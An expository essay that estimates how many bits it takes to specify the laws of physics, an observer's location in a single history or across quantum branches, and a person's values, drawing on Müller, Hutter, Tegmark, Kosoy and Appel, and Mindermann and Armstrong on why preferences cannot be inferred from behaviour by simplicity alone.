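In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller starts from an observer's state instead of a world in which the observer must be located. The state is a finite string of bits that covers everything in the observer's memory and current observations, conscious or not. He postulates that this string alone fixes the chance of each possible next state. The chance is higher when the next state makes the whole string easier to compress, so the observer's future follows the predictions of Solomonoff's method. Without assuming an external world, Müller proves that observers of this kind will probably have experiences that fit a world with simple probabilistic laws.

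In McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, Müller defends this view against the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes a physical world exists independently of observers. On the usual view, a person is a pattern realised in a particular brain at a particular place, and saying where that is takes further information. Müller denies there is any such information, because he thinks a person is just the pattern.

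Müller applies this to Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from random fluctuations, complete with false memories. Some cosmological models contain far more of them than ordinary brains. If a Boltzmann brain and an ordinary brain both contain the pattern that is you, then on the usual view you are one of them and don't know which. Müller thinks asking which one you are is like asking whether the number five is really the fingers of the left hand or the right. He thinks the proper question is what will happen next, and he argues that ordinary experiences are far more likely than sudden heat and disintegration, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

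McQueen objects that an observer's state includes unconscious information. Müller's 2019 paper mentions an insect crossing the edge of a table. Its nervous system may register the edge before the insect is aware of it. Similarly, a Boltzmann brain's state might contain traces of the hot chaos around it, which would make its disintegration easy to predict. Müller replies that almost all Boltzmann brains are almost uncorrelated with their surroundings, so what they observe next can't be compressed.

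This reply is incomplete, because there are a great many chaotic futures and their small probabilities might add up to a large one. Müller says he is offering only the intuition, and that the exact argument is about whether a short program gives a probability distribution that fits both the past and the future. A program that predicts order up to now and noise afterwards has to specify when the order stops, which takes extra bits. That supports his conclusion, though McQueen is right that some possible states would contain a warning.

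McQueen also asks what Müller's probabilities are probabilities of. If selves move from state to state, then when a person splits into two copies, one copy seems to be left without a self. If selves are only bundles of connected states, something has to connect them, usually continuity in space and time, which Müller's unembedded patterns lack. Müller answers that his theory needs no notion of a self beyond the states. He compares it with quantum mechanics, which gives reliable predictions although physicists disagree about what its probabilities mean. The comparison helps him less than he suggests, because many people can check a quantum prediction together, whereas only the person concerned could check what it is like to wake up as a copy.

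Müller (2026), in *Algorithmic Idealism*, uses the case of a dying patient to show which questions he thinks a description of the world can't answer. The patient has paid a company to scan him and simulate him on a computer, and he asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that they already know everything that will happen, so there is nothing left to ask. Müller accepts that "where am I?" has an answer among the facts, since the patient can ask instead where the patient with his name and ID number is. Perry would add that this works only if the patient knows his name and number. A patient with amnesia could read the whole hospital register without learning which entry was his, until he looked at his wristband. But Müller's question about the simulation would remain even then, because the simulated patient will say he has just woken up whatever the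 truth is.

Müller's view removes the observer's location as an extra fact, but the bits needed to specify it still count. His theorem about the external world considers a world together with a computable pointer, which tracks the observer's string inside it, much as one might track a brain through the galaxy for several years. Together they yield a probability distribution μ for the string, and the chance that the observer's experiences come to match μ is at least 2^(−K(μ)). A program for the world followed by one for the pointer specifies μ, so K(μ) is at most their combined length plus a constant. If no shorter description exists, each extra bit in the pointer halves this lower bound, just as an extra bit in a hypothesis halves its weight under the universal prior.

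The saving also applies only to the observer's own case. McQueen and Müller note that predicting what a friend will see requires a different pointer, aimed at the friend's brain within the world. Even on the observer-first view, singling out another person means specifying where that person is or which pattern to look for.

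## How many bits the laws take, and how many an address takes

In a large enough universe, most addresses are longer than the laws, though Earth's or a person's might not be. In our universe, the known laws probably take between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand bits to specify. An address takes from about a hundred bits to more than 10⁵⁰, depending on what it has to single out and whether it includes the outcomes of chance events.

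### The laws

*Complexity and Intelligence* uses 500 bits as a placeholder for the size of the laws. In plain text, that would be about 62 characters, or one line of print.

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2010) roughly estimates the description length of known physics. He takes the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and forces except gravity, adds a theory of gravity, and treats the combination as complete. The equations fit on one line, so about 500 bits are enough for a reader who already knows what the symbols mean. A machine also needs about 20 measured constants, which bring the total to a page, a second page that defines the symbols and operations, and a third that builds up numbers and sets from scratch. Hutter estimates that a C program simulating the universe would take about ten pages, which is 20,000 characters or 160,000 bits.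 He guesses that the shortest program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits.

Hutter calls these numbers a quick rule of thumb. He warns that the three pages of axioms are probably inconsistent, that it isn't obvious how to turn them into a program, and that the theory doesn't predict the outcomes of random events. A firm upper bound would require a working program, and nobody has written one.

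Existing programs simulate only parts of physics. A simple simulation of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, takes a few hundred lines of code. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 300 lines come to 96,000 bits. General software for solving physicists' equations can run to a megabyte, or eight million bits, but much of that code is there to make it run faster, and running time doesn't count toward description length. Hutter's figure of 160,000 bits therefore looks reasonable for a plainly written program. His figure of 16,000 is harder to check because it depends on how much the program could be shortened.

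The constants alone make 500 bits look too low. Hutter points out that observations have limited accuracy, so they justify only a limited number of a constant's digits, even if it has infinitely many with no pattern. For well-behaved theories, n observations justify a precision of about 1/√n, which takes about ½ log₂ n bits to write. A trillion observations would justify about 20 bits per constant, so 20 constants would take about 400 bits. That leaves 100 bits, or a dozen characters, for everything else. A deeper theory might derive the constants from something simpler, and 500 bits could then be enough. A reference machine with calculus built in would also shorten the program, perhaps by thousands of bits, so none of these figures is precise.

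String theory, a candidate for unifying the Standard Model with gravity, has essentially no constants to measure. But it requires extra dimensions of space, which can be curled up in many ways. The theory is elegant because it describes all of these possibilities, and a description of our universe must also specify which one we live in. Hutter expects this to bring the program back to about the same length. Physicists often quote 10⁵⁰⁰ as the number of possibilities, and choosing one of that many takes about 1,660 bits.

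Hutter gives no separate figure for the initial condition. The comparisons below assume that it is simple.

### Why Hutter counts the address

If we judged theories by program length alone, we would choose a useless one. Hutter illustrates this by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The resulting endless string contains every finite string of digits, including a complete high-resolution film of our universe. The program that prints this string is shorter than any theory in physics, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies where our film begins, which takes about as many bits as the film itself.

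Hutter therefore calls a theory complete only if it also locates the observer. Between two complete theories he chooses the one with the smaller total:

Length(initial conditions) + Length(evolution) + Length(localisation).

Here "evolution" means the laws and "localisation" means the address. In the formal version, a program q generates the universe, and a second program s reads the result and prints what one observer sees, such as the recording of one video camera. Hutter selects the pair with the smallest combined length from those that reproduce all the observations so far. The program s contains both the camera's location and a bridge rule that turns the physical state around the camera into a recording, but Hutter's numbers include only the location.

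Under this rule, each step by which astronomers moved us away from the centre added bits to the description. Treating Earth as one of eight planets circling the Sun added three bits to its address. The Sun-centred model also needed a routine for converting its predictions into what someone on Earth would see. If the two models had been equally accurate, the Sun-centred one would have been better only if its account of the orbits saved more bits than these additions required. Kepler's version was also more accurate, which counts in its favour because Hutter adds the length of a table of corrections to any model that gets digits wrong.

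### The address in a universe without chance

For the moment, suppose the laws fix everything that happens. Hutter locates a person in three stages:

1. There are about 10¹¹ galaxies with about 10¹¹ stars each. He triples this to include stars that have already died, which gives 3 × 10²² stars. If the program numbers them by date of formation, the Sun's number takes about 75 bits.
2. Choosing Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits.
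3. Choosing one of 7 billion people takes 33 bits.

The total is 111 bits, less than a typical sentence of plain text. It depends little on the astronomical estimates, since a star count off by a factor of a thousand would change it by only 10 bits.

Hutter leaves out the program that recognises stars, planets and people. The simulation produces values of physical fields, and a program can't number the stars until it can identify which patches of those fields are stars. Recognising a person is surely harder. Nobody knows how many bits this takes, but it could easily be more than 111. The same recogniser works for every person, though, so adding people to the universe wouldn't make it longer.

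Also, 33 bits are enough only if the program already has the date, because 7 billion was the number of people alive when Hutter was writing. Numbering everyone ever born, a little over 100 billion by common estimates, would take 37 bits and require no date. Picking out one second in an eighty-year life would take another 32 bits.

Coordinates avoid the need for a recogniser. Hutter says they would take more bits than his numbering but still very few. He doesn't give a figure, but we can work one out from standard values for the observable universe, which is about 8.8 × 10²⁶ metres across and 13.8 billion years (4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds) old. Physicists expect ordinary ideas of space and time to fail at the Planck length and Planck time, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres and 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, so finer coordinates may have no meaning.

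| Resolution | Bits for each of three directions | Bits for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metre and one second | 90 | 59 | about 330 |
| Planck length and Planck time | 206 | 203 | about 820 |

On these figures the address is much shorter than the laws. At a resolution of one metre, it is about one-fiftieth of Hutter's lower figure for the laws and about one five-hundredth of his higher one. The two would be comparable only if the laws took as few as 500 bits, and the address would then be longer at Planck resolution. Earth would still take more bits to describe than the universe, but only about two per cent more if the laws take 16,000 bits.

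The observable universe is a sphere centred on us, so restricting the coordinates to that sphere already uses our location. A program that simulates the universe would simulate everything outside the sphere too, and Hutter notes that in inflation models, in which space expanded enormously soon after the Big Bang, the whole is vastly larger than the visible part. Each doubling of the universe's width adds three bits to the address, so the universe would have to be about 10^1,570 times wider than the part we can see for the address to reach 16,000 bits. We could not check a size anywhere near that large, but nothing we have observed rules it out. In an infinite universe, there is no upper limit on the address's length, because addresses of any given length can cover only a finite number of places.

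### What chance adds

Quantum mechanics, as physicists usually understand it, predicts only the probabilities of events. So a program containing the laws can compute those probabilities, but it needs a record of the outcomes to print what happened.

Suppose N independent events each have two equally likely outcomes, like coin flips. Under the laws, all 2^N possible sequences of outcomes are then equally likely, so by the counting argument naming one usually takes about N bits. If the probabilities are unequal, naming an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. An outcome with a one-in-eight chance takes 3 bits, and the alternative, with a seven-in-eight chance, takes about 0.2.

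Hutter includes these bits when he extends his rule to theories with chance. A theory's total length is then the length of its programs plus log₂(1/P), where P is the probability of what the observer saw under that theory. He considers a string of 28 binary digits that looks like coin flips but is the beginning of π. The coin-flip theory has a very short program but needs 28 more bits to specify the outcomes. A program for π is longer but needs no additional bits, so its total is shorter when the string is long enough.

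No such program is known for quantum events such as radioactive decay. A gram of radium contains about 2.7 × 10²¹ atoms, and about 37 billion of them decay each second. Recording which ones decayed takes about 37 bits per decay, or more than a trillion bits for one second. That record is millions of times longer than Hutter's program for the laws.

He writes that quantum chance adds "huge additive constants" to otherwise elegant theories, but he ignores it when he calculates the address. This is reasonable for comparing theories, because if two rivals leave the same events unpredicted, the record of those events adds the same number of bits to both. Those bits do count, however, toward the number needed to single out one history.

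### Tegmark's quantum argument

Tegmark thinks the bits that record chance events belong to the address and not to the universe. He imagines a physicist named Angélica who prepares n silver atoms so that their spins all point up along one axis, then measures each spin along a perpendicular axis. Each result is up or down with equal probability, and she writes the results as a string of n binary digits.

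If quantum states never collapse, all 2^n strings occur, and a different version of Angélica writes each one. The laws and the starting state still determine the quantum state that contains all of them, so that state is about as simple as it was before the experiment. But a typical Angélica has a sheet of n patternless digits. If she had measured along the original axis, every result would have been up, and describing her sheet would have taken almost no information.

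Tegmark believes the irregularities we see in the sky arose in a similar way:

1. The quantum state of the early universe was simple and favoured no location.
2. The uncertainty principle prevents matter from being perfectly uniform and perfectly still at once, just as it prevents a pencil from balancing on its tip forever. The state therefore contained many slightly different arrangements of matter.
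3. Gravity amplified the differences. The quantum state came to include one branch in which a planet formed in a certain place and another in which it formed a metre further north.
4. Objects constantly interact with their surroundings, which prevents an observer in one branch from noticing the others. This process is called decoherence. Tegmark reports that even the weak effects of solar neutrinos and leftover radiation from the Big Bang keep a bowling ball's position definite to within a small fraction of an atom's radius.

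Each branch has its planets in particular places, but the state as a whole still favours no location. If Tegmark is right, the star positions that astronomers have catalogued don't belong in a compact description of the universe. They only help to specify which branch the astronomers are in.

Tegmark argues that the universe can still be computed, even though the amplification in the third step also magnifies any rounding error. In his account, only the contents of the individual branches are chaotic. The equation for the whole quantum state is linear, so small errors in the state don't grow this way, and a program can calculate it to any chosen accuracy.

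Printing one particular Angélica's sheet takes about n bits whether or not quantum states collapse. Those bits specify which Angélica is meant on the many-worlds view, but what happened on the collapse view. Tegmark's argument therefore depends on the many-worlds view.

### Ćirković's objections

In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, Ćirković (2001) argues that several considerations make Tegmark's hypothesis less probable, though he doesn't claim to refute it. He first distinguishes the information in the whole quantum state from the *apparent* information that observers find in their own branch, and he thinks physics can deal only with the apparent kind. Tegmark could agree that physicists work with apparent information, because they have to measure where the galaxies are even if the whole is simple. In terms of description length, most of this apparent information is the address of a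 branch.

Ćirković also argues that the branches would have to be completely isolated from each other, since correlations between them could hold an enormous amount of information. He cites the physicist Rainer Plaga's proposal to use trapped ions to detect the influence of one branch on another. In a thought experiment by David Deutsch, two branches merge again, and an observer remembers seeing a single definite result although both results must have been present.

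If branches could influence each other, the question "which branch?" might not always have a definite answer. But the whole state would be no more complicated, because the correlations between branches would also follow from the laws and the initial condition. Ćirković mentions this as a possible reply, provided that the laws are deterministic. Only true randomness would make the whole state complicated, as Tegmark concedes.

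Another objection, from Ćirković, is that Tegmark's hypothesis can't accommodate any loss of information in black holes. Stephen Hawking had proposed that a black hole can evaporate completely and destroy the information about whatever fell in. Such a loss would break Tegmark's assumption that the same quantum equation always holds, but it wouldn't necessarily lengthen the description of the universe. In Hawking's proposal a definite quantum state turns into a mixture of states, and a short rule could determine that mixture, just as a short rule specifies the even mixture that Chen proposed for the beginning of the universe. Hawking gave up the idea in 2004.

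Finally, Ćirković objects that every painting by Bruegel would already have been present, in some sense, in the early universe. He considers this extreme reductionism and points out that several ambitious reductionist theories in cosmology have failed. Those failures are weak evidence against a different theory, and his own comparison to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book suggests a better answer. The library contains Plato's works, but directions to them would be about as long as the works themselves. Similarly, the early universe would have contained Bruegel's paintings, but the address needed to locate them would supply nearly all the information.

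### The cost of a branch

In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, the cryptographer Finney (2005) argues that the length of this address is a problem for the many-worlds view. He assumes that the shortest program for an observer first generates a universe and then locates the observer inside it. If the universe splits at every quantum event, he argues, locating the observer takes exponentially more information, so the universal prior would give almost no weight to observers in such a universe. He credits the objection to the computer engineer Wei Dai.

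Picking out one event in a single history of a million events takes 20 bits. If each event could go two ways and all the resulting branches exist, the number of branches grows exponentially, doubling with each event, so picking out one branch takes a million bits.

A single history with true randomness takes no fewer bits to describe, because its program has to include the outcome of every event. Finney therefore concludes that a universe has a short description only if its randomness is fake. A short program called a pseudo-random number generator can turn a short starting number, the seed, into a long string of digits that looks patternless. In such a universe, the seed would have determined every apparently random event that led to our births. Schmidhuber has made a similar proposal. Hutter adds that anyone who found the generator could predict every quantum event, but nobody has found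 one.

Finney's objection also overstates the number of bits needed to specify a branch, because many branches can contain the same observer. *Summary of UDASSA*, which outlines how to apply the universal prior to observers, emphasises that even exact copies add to a pattern's weight. The weights of all the branch numbers that lead to the same experiences add up, as they do for addresses in space. If a fraction f of equally weighted branches contain those experiences, locating them effectively takes log₂(1/f) bits, however many branches there are.

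An event in a distant galaxy that makes no difference to the observer therefore adds no bits. An event whose outcome the observer records does add bits, and Angélica's n digits still take n bits. Finney considers the possibility that we occupy many branches but finds it bizarre, because he takes it to mean that most branches contain us. The calculation doesn't require most branches to contain us. If only one in 2^1,000 did, locating us would take 1,000 bits.

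Yudkowsky's remark about finding Earth in *Complexity and Intelligence* concerns a program that has to print one exact planet, which is much more demanding than printing a stream of experiences. Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, and thermal disorder in ordinary rock amounts to a few bits per atom, so listing their arrangement would take more than 10⁵⁰ bits.

In a universe without chance, the program could avoid the list by running the laws and going to the right coordinates, which would take only the length of the laws plus a few hundred bits. This doesn't work with quantum branching. Tiny quantum differences grow as atoms collide, so the branches probably include nearly every arrangement that Earth's atoms could have taken, and choosing one takes about as many bits as listing it. Similarly, every possible short pattern occurred somewhere in Rule 30, so giving a pattern's location instead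 of listing it saved no bits.

### Goals that don't need one exact branch

A goal seldom depends on the position of every atom. Someone who wants an AI to act on a certain person's wishes doesn't care whether a particular radium atom decayed last Tuesday. A program that defines such a goal can therefore leave the branch open:

1. It uses the laws to generate all the branches.
2. In each branch, it searches for whatever fits a description D.
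3. It calculates what the goal requires from each match, such as the person's answer to a question.
4. It averages the results, giving each branch its quantum probability as a weight.

This program contains the laws, the calculation, D, and a short routine for searching and averaging. It contains no branch number, so selection adds only the lengths of D and the routine. Choosing one of the m matches would take another log₂ m bits, but the program averages over all of them instead.

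For example, suppose 1,000 coin flips determine the history of a toy world, and the first 40 decide whether a certain person is born. Naming one history takes 1,000 bits, while naming only the first 40 results takes 40 bits and leaves 2⁹⁶⁰ histories, which the program can average over. If someone later decides that the 41st flip matters too, including its result takes one more bit.

An address isn't always necessary, because some descriptions fit only one thing. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ artificial organisms and prints the one with the highest score. Specifying an organism by number would take up to 147 bits, but the program doesn't need the number because the scoring rule already selects the organism. If someone then made a few million random changes to the organisms, describing the result would take far more bits, because no short rule would specify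 the changes.

The description must be detailed enough that accidental matches don't dominate the average. Suppose each branch has V places whose contents resemble coin flips, D specifies k bits, and the intended person exists in a fraction w of the branches. An average branch then has about V/2^k accidental matches and w intended ones. If V is 2³³⁰, the number of places that the metre-and-second coordinates can distinguish, and w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then with a 450-bit description the accidental matches have about a millionth of the weight of the intended ones. The number of branches doesn't affect this ratio, because adding branches increases both kinds of match in proportion.

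The true value of w could be far smaller, since a person's birth depends on a long chain of accidents. Each halving of w adds one bit to the description. The description might be long, but it only has to distinguish the person from everything else that might match, without specifying the rest of the branch.

With averaging, the goal depends on everyone who fits D rather than on one person in one history. That includes people whose lives went differently in ways that D doesn't mention. If half of them want to live by the sea and half in the mountains, the average might be a compromise that none of them would choose. Adding detail to D reduces this problem, but each further fifty-fifty fact adds one bit to its length.

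Hutter calls the number of bits needed to locate an observer tiny because he considers a single history, leaves out chance, and compares that number with the bits a better theory saves. Yudkowsky calls the number vast because he wants to locate one exact planet among all the branches. Both can be right, since they are locating different things. The figures below exclude the laws themselves, which take 16,000 to 160,000 bits by Hutter's estimates.

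| Target | Method | Additional bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | Number the stars | 75, plus a program that recognises stars |
| One living person, in a single history | Number the stars, planets and people | 111, plus programs that recognise them |
| One cubic metre during one second, in a single history | Coordinates within the observable universe | About 330 |
| One Planck-sized place and time, in a single history | Coordinates within the observable universe | About 820 |
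| Everyone who fits a description D, in all branches | Search and average | The length of D, plus a short routine |
| One exact history with N fair two-way events | Record every outcome | About N |
| Earth with every atom in place, among all branches | List the atoms or specify the branch | More than 10⁵⁰ |

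## From a place in the world to what a person wants

Suppose Ana is standing in the cubic metre that a 330-bit address picks out. A program that generates the universe and goes to this address gets the values of physical fields at a great many points, none of them labelled "Ana", "what she sees" or "what she wants". To turn these values into a goal, the program needs more bits to separate Ana from everything else in the cubic metre, translate the fields into what she perceives and does, and infer what she wants.

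### The boundary and the bridge rule

Drawing the boundary at Ana's skin, an obvious place, would include the bacteria in her gut and leave out the diary she relies on to remember things. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) criticises standard models of ideal agents for dividing the universe sharply into agent and environment, because this division isn't clearly a well-defined property of the physical universe. Whoever writes the program therefore has to choose a boundary. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) draws it around the whole brain. Hutter's method of locating observers uses the signals in their sensory nerves, and Leuenberger objects that damage to the visual cortex would change a person's experience even if those signals stayed the same. The whole brain also seems the better choice for finding out what Ana wants,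 because that depends on much more than what reaches her eyes.

The bridge rule, as Kosoy and Appel define it, translates the basic quantities of a physical theory, such as the quantum wavefunction, into an agent's observations, such as the pixel values of a camera. It also translates the agent's actions, such as the signals to a robot's arm, into those quantities. Ana's observations might be the signals in her sensory nerves, and her actions might be the movements of her muscles, including the ones she speaks with.

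Kosoy and Appel think that a bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics but far fewer than a full state of the universe. They count the agent's location as part of the rule, but in a single history the location takes only a few hundred bits, so if they are right, nearly all the remaining bits must come from the translation. They give no figure, and their judgement allows a huge range, since Hutter's estimates for the laws are between 16,000 and 160,000 bits, while listing the atoms of Earth alone would take more than 10⁵⁰.

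Their lower limit may be too high for a simple camera. The sensor is a regular grid, so a rule could give its position, its tilt, the spacing of its cells and the exposure time in perhaps a thousand bits, and then count the electrons in each cell. The program for the laws already has to define electrons, so the rule doesn't need to. If the camera moves, the rule also needs a routine for following it. Brains are much harder. Their billions of nerve cells don't lie in a grid, and the rule has to recognise each one by its shape and behaviour, so a rule for Ana could easily be longer than the laws.

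A successful translation doesn't show that there is an agent at the specified location. Kosoy and Appel remark that specifying an interface for a clump of dust in outer space is about as hard as specifying one for a robot. A program could treat the motion of some grains as the dust's "observations" and the motion of others as its "actions", and we couldn't tell from the number of bits that the dust wants nothing.

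### An upper bound on the complexity of values

Take a long but finite list of choices, and let Ana's values be a table of which option she would prefer in each. This table is a finite object, so it has a description length, and the steps so far put a ceiling on it:

K(values) ≤ K(laws and initial condition) + address + bridge rule + extraction procedure + constant.

The extraction procedure is the program that infers Ana's preferences from the bridge rule's output. Each term is the length of a program that can use the results of the programs before it. The programs are self-delimiting, so a short fixed routine can read and run them one after another, then print the table. The constant is the length of that routine. The routine works even if the universe is infinite, since it can stop generating the universe after reaching Ana.

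Suppose the laws take 160,000 bits, the address 330, and the bridge rule and the extraction procedure a million each. The last two numbers are invented to illustrate the scale. The total is about 2.2 million bits, or 270 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. However long the list of choices, the table would contain no more than that much information beyond the list itself.

Leuenberger applies the same reasoning to whole brains. He puts the brain's memory capacity at at least a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) and expects a randomly assembled mind to need a description of about that length. The brain of a person who really lived would need a far shorter one, because a program could generate the universe and extract the brain from it, much as a short program can generate the digits of π.

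Leuenberger assumes that the laws fix everything that happens. If they don't, Ana's values depend partly on chance, for instance on which mutations she inherited and whom she met. The address must then include every chance outcome that affects the table, unless the program averages over people who resemble her. Suppose an event with two equally likely outcomes decides whether she prefers the sea or the mountains. Including the outcome in the address takes one bit, the same as writing down her preference, so it saves nothing. Pointing therefore saves bits only on the values that follow from the laws and from facts already in the address.

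The bound also bears on the claim that human values are too complex to write down. Arbital's version of the claim, which is stated in terms of description length, rules out only a simple "non-meta" solution, meaning one for an AI that must be complete when its designers finish it and can't learn anything more by looking at humans. Without some such restriction, a short pointer would disprove the claim, because a program that locates Ana and prints her values is itself a description of them in Kolmogorov's sense. If that program takes only 10,000 bits, her values have a description length of at most about 10,000 bits, however many books it would take to list them.

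Pointing and describing still differ in practice. People can write "what Ana wants", and might one day write the four programs in the bound, without knowing the content of the table. But nobody could run those programs, because simulating the universe up to Ana's birth would take far more computation than anyone has. Kolmogorov's time-limited version of description length would therefore exclude the four programs under any time limit people could meet, and a direct description might well be the shortest one left.

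### How long a direct description might be

*How Complex Are Individual Differences?* collects several estimates of how much information a person contains. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record, for a total of about 6 billion bits (750 megabytes). Most of the genome is the same in everyone, so recording how one person differs from a reference genome takes about 125 megabytes by one method and possibly only a few megabytes by better ones.

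The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people remember about a billion bits from 70 years of learning, based on tests of how much they retained from reading, pictures and their own past. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a computer copy of a brain are much larger. Recording 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁵ connections, at 8 bytes per connection, takes 8,000 terabytes. Recording the type, position and velocity of every molecule takes more than ten billion times as much.

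| Direct description | Approximate bits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from a reference genome | 10⁷ to 10⁹ | The reference genome and everything a full genome leaves out |
| Full genome | 6 × 10⁹ | Everything learned, and the cells and surroundings in which a body develops |
| What a person remembers | 10⁹ | Inborn tendencies, and skills and feelings that memory tests don't measure |
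| Neurons and their connections | 6 × 10¹⁶ | Most of the brain's chemistry, and the rest of the body |
| Every molecule in the brain | 2 × 10²⁷ | Quantum states, and the rest of the body |

The genome can't be enough by itself, because in twin studies covering thousands of traits, genetic differences account for about half of the variation on average. The figures for the brain, however, probably overstate its description length, because they measure storage space and the contents may be highly repetitive. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* notes that patients who have had a hemisphere removed or disconnected typically recover well, which suggests a lot of redundancy.

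These numbers are also not directly comparable with the 2.2 million bits above, because the descriptions in the table don't include what a person wants. A file can list every neuron in Ana's brain without recording whether she would rather live by the sea. A program that starts from the file doesn't need the laws or the address, but it still needs an extraction procedure and much of the bridge rule.

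### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work out what an agent wants from what it does. They represent wants as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They usually assume that the agent gets as much reward as it can, perhaps with some random mistakes.

Even then, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour determines the reward function except for a "potential" that depends on the situation. If a traveller receives five pounds whenever she enters a town and pays five pounds whenever she leaves it, any round trip that begins and ends outside the town earns the same total as before. She has no reason to change her route, so nobody could detect the payments by watching her. Observing people in different surroundings helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice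 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the inferred reward will transfer to new ones, even if some ambiguity remains.

People don't always act in their own interest, though, and this causes a worse problem. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair: a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's complete behaviour, called a *policy* and written π, is what the planner produces from R, so p(R) = π. They assume the AI knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R.

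A person's policy alone can't determine their reward function, because any reward function fits any policy. For any reward function R and policy π, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

For example, suppose Ana buys chocolate in shops that sell one dark bar and one milk bar, and she always takes the one by the till. She prefers dark, which gives her a reward of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for milk. But she is impulsive, and her planner adds 0.5 to whichever bar is by the till before choosing the higher number. When the milk bar is by the till, it scores 0.8 and beats the dark bar's 0.6. The table shows this intended pair of planner and reward, and four others that produce the same behaviour.

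| Planner | Reward | What an AI maximising this reward would give her |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 to the bar by the till, then takes the higher (intended) | Dark 0.6, milk 0.3 | Dark |
| Reverses the signs of the rewards, then does the same | Dark −0.6, milk −0.3 | Milk |
| Takes the bar by the till whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Either |
| Takes the higher reward | 1 for the bar by the till, 0 for the other | The bar by the till |
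| Takes the lower reward | −1 for the bar by the till, 0 for the other | The other bar |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the last three pairs degenerate. In the third row, Ana wants nothing and follows a rule. In the fourth, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. In the fifth, she is perfectly irrational and does exactly what she hates. Watching her in more shops wouldn't rule out any of these pairs. For example, she would take the dark bar if neither bar were by the till, but a small change to each pair would account for that choice.

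The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, as the universal prior does. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this doesn't work:

1. Take the shortest description of any pair that fits π.
2. A short routine that applies the planner to the reward turns it into a description of π.
3. Another short routine turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the third row, it makes π the planner and sets every reward to zero.
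4. Each degenerate pair therefore takes at most c bits more than the simplest pair, where c is the combined length of these routines.

Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward also takes only a few bits, so the pair in the second row is about as simple as the intended one. Mindermann and Armstrong concede that some reference machines avoid this result. One could build a machine on which the program "0" prints the intended pair and every other pair takes a million bits, but the builder would already have to know the intended pair.

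### Whether the intended pair could still be the simplest

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the intended pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones, but the proof doesn't show this. They point out that an accurate planner would have to include many details about human biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and thinkers have failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of rationality.

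These arguments show that the intended pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If Ana's brain works by pursuing certain rewards with certain biases, the intended pair might be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. A history of the universe can also be split into laws and an initial condition in degenerate ways, such as a blank initial condition and a law that lists everything that happens. Few physicists would take this as a reason to stop looking for simple laws.

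However, the comparison with physics has a limit. Someone who only wants to predict Ana can use any of the five pairs, since they all make the same predictions. But an AI that acts for her needs the right reward, because it will try to increase that reward. Armstrong makes this distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he says that people attribute preferences to a system in order to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting the system.

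Even if the intended pair were the simplest, its advantage would be small. If reversing the signs took five extra bits, for example, the universal prior would favour the intended pair over its opposite by only 32 to 1, and a different reference machine could remove or reverse that advantage.

Armstrong later argued, more simply in his view, that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour (*Preferences and biases, the information argument*). *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates this with someone bidding for milk or dark chocolate. In Ana's case, swapping the 0.6 and the 0.3 would leave her behaviour in the original shops unchanged, because the bonus of 0.5 outweighs the difference either way. The intended pair therefore contains a bit that those purchases don't reveal, namely which chocolate she likes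 better. Her choice in a shop with neither bar by the till would reveal that bit if we already knew her planner, but it wouldn't rule out the planner that reverses the signs.

### What an extraction procedure has to assume

A program that simulates Ana has access to her entire brain as well as her behaviour, but Armstrong argues in *Learning human preferences* that this kind of access isn't enough to identify what a person wants. He imagines a diagram of an agent's algorithm with modules called "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector", and then erases the names. The arrows between the modules remain, but beliefs and preferences can swap names without changing the diagram. One can also redraw the boundaries so that the action selector contains almost everything and the preferences module only passes information through. This version is simpler because it doesn't need to include where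 the real boundaries are. Armstrong also agrees with a commenter that preferences may be an interpretation that onlookers make, in which case no part of the brain would correspond to them.

Mindermann and Armstrong's solution is to add *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that can't be deduced from observation alone. Armstrong suggests, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that a red face and shouting indicate anger, and that sudden changes in preferences usually accompany a personal crisis. In Ana's case, "people buy things by the till on impulse" would count against the fourth row, and "people usually do better than chance at getting what they want" would count against the fifth.

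Each assumption makes the extraction procedure longer. Armstrong hopes that a few will be enough, but he also considers the possibility that beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled for even a long list of examples to separate. An AI that already understood human concepts might need only a short reference to a body of psychological research. This reference would be another pointer, and its description length would again depend on what the AI already knew.

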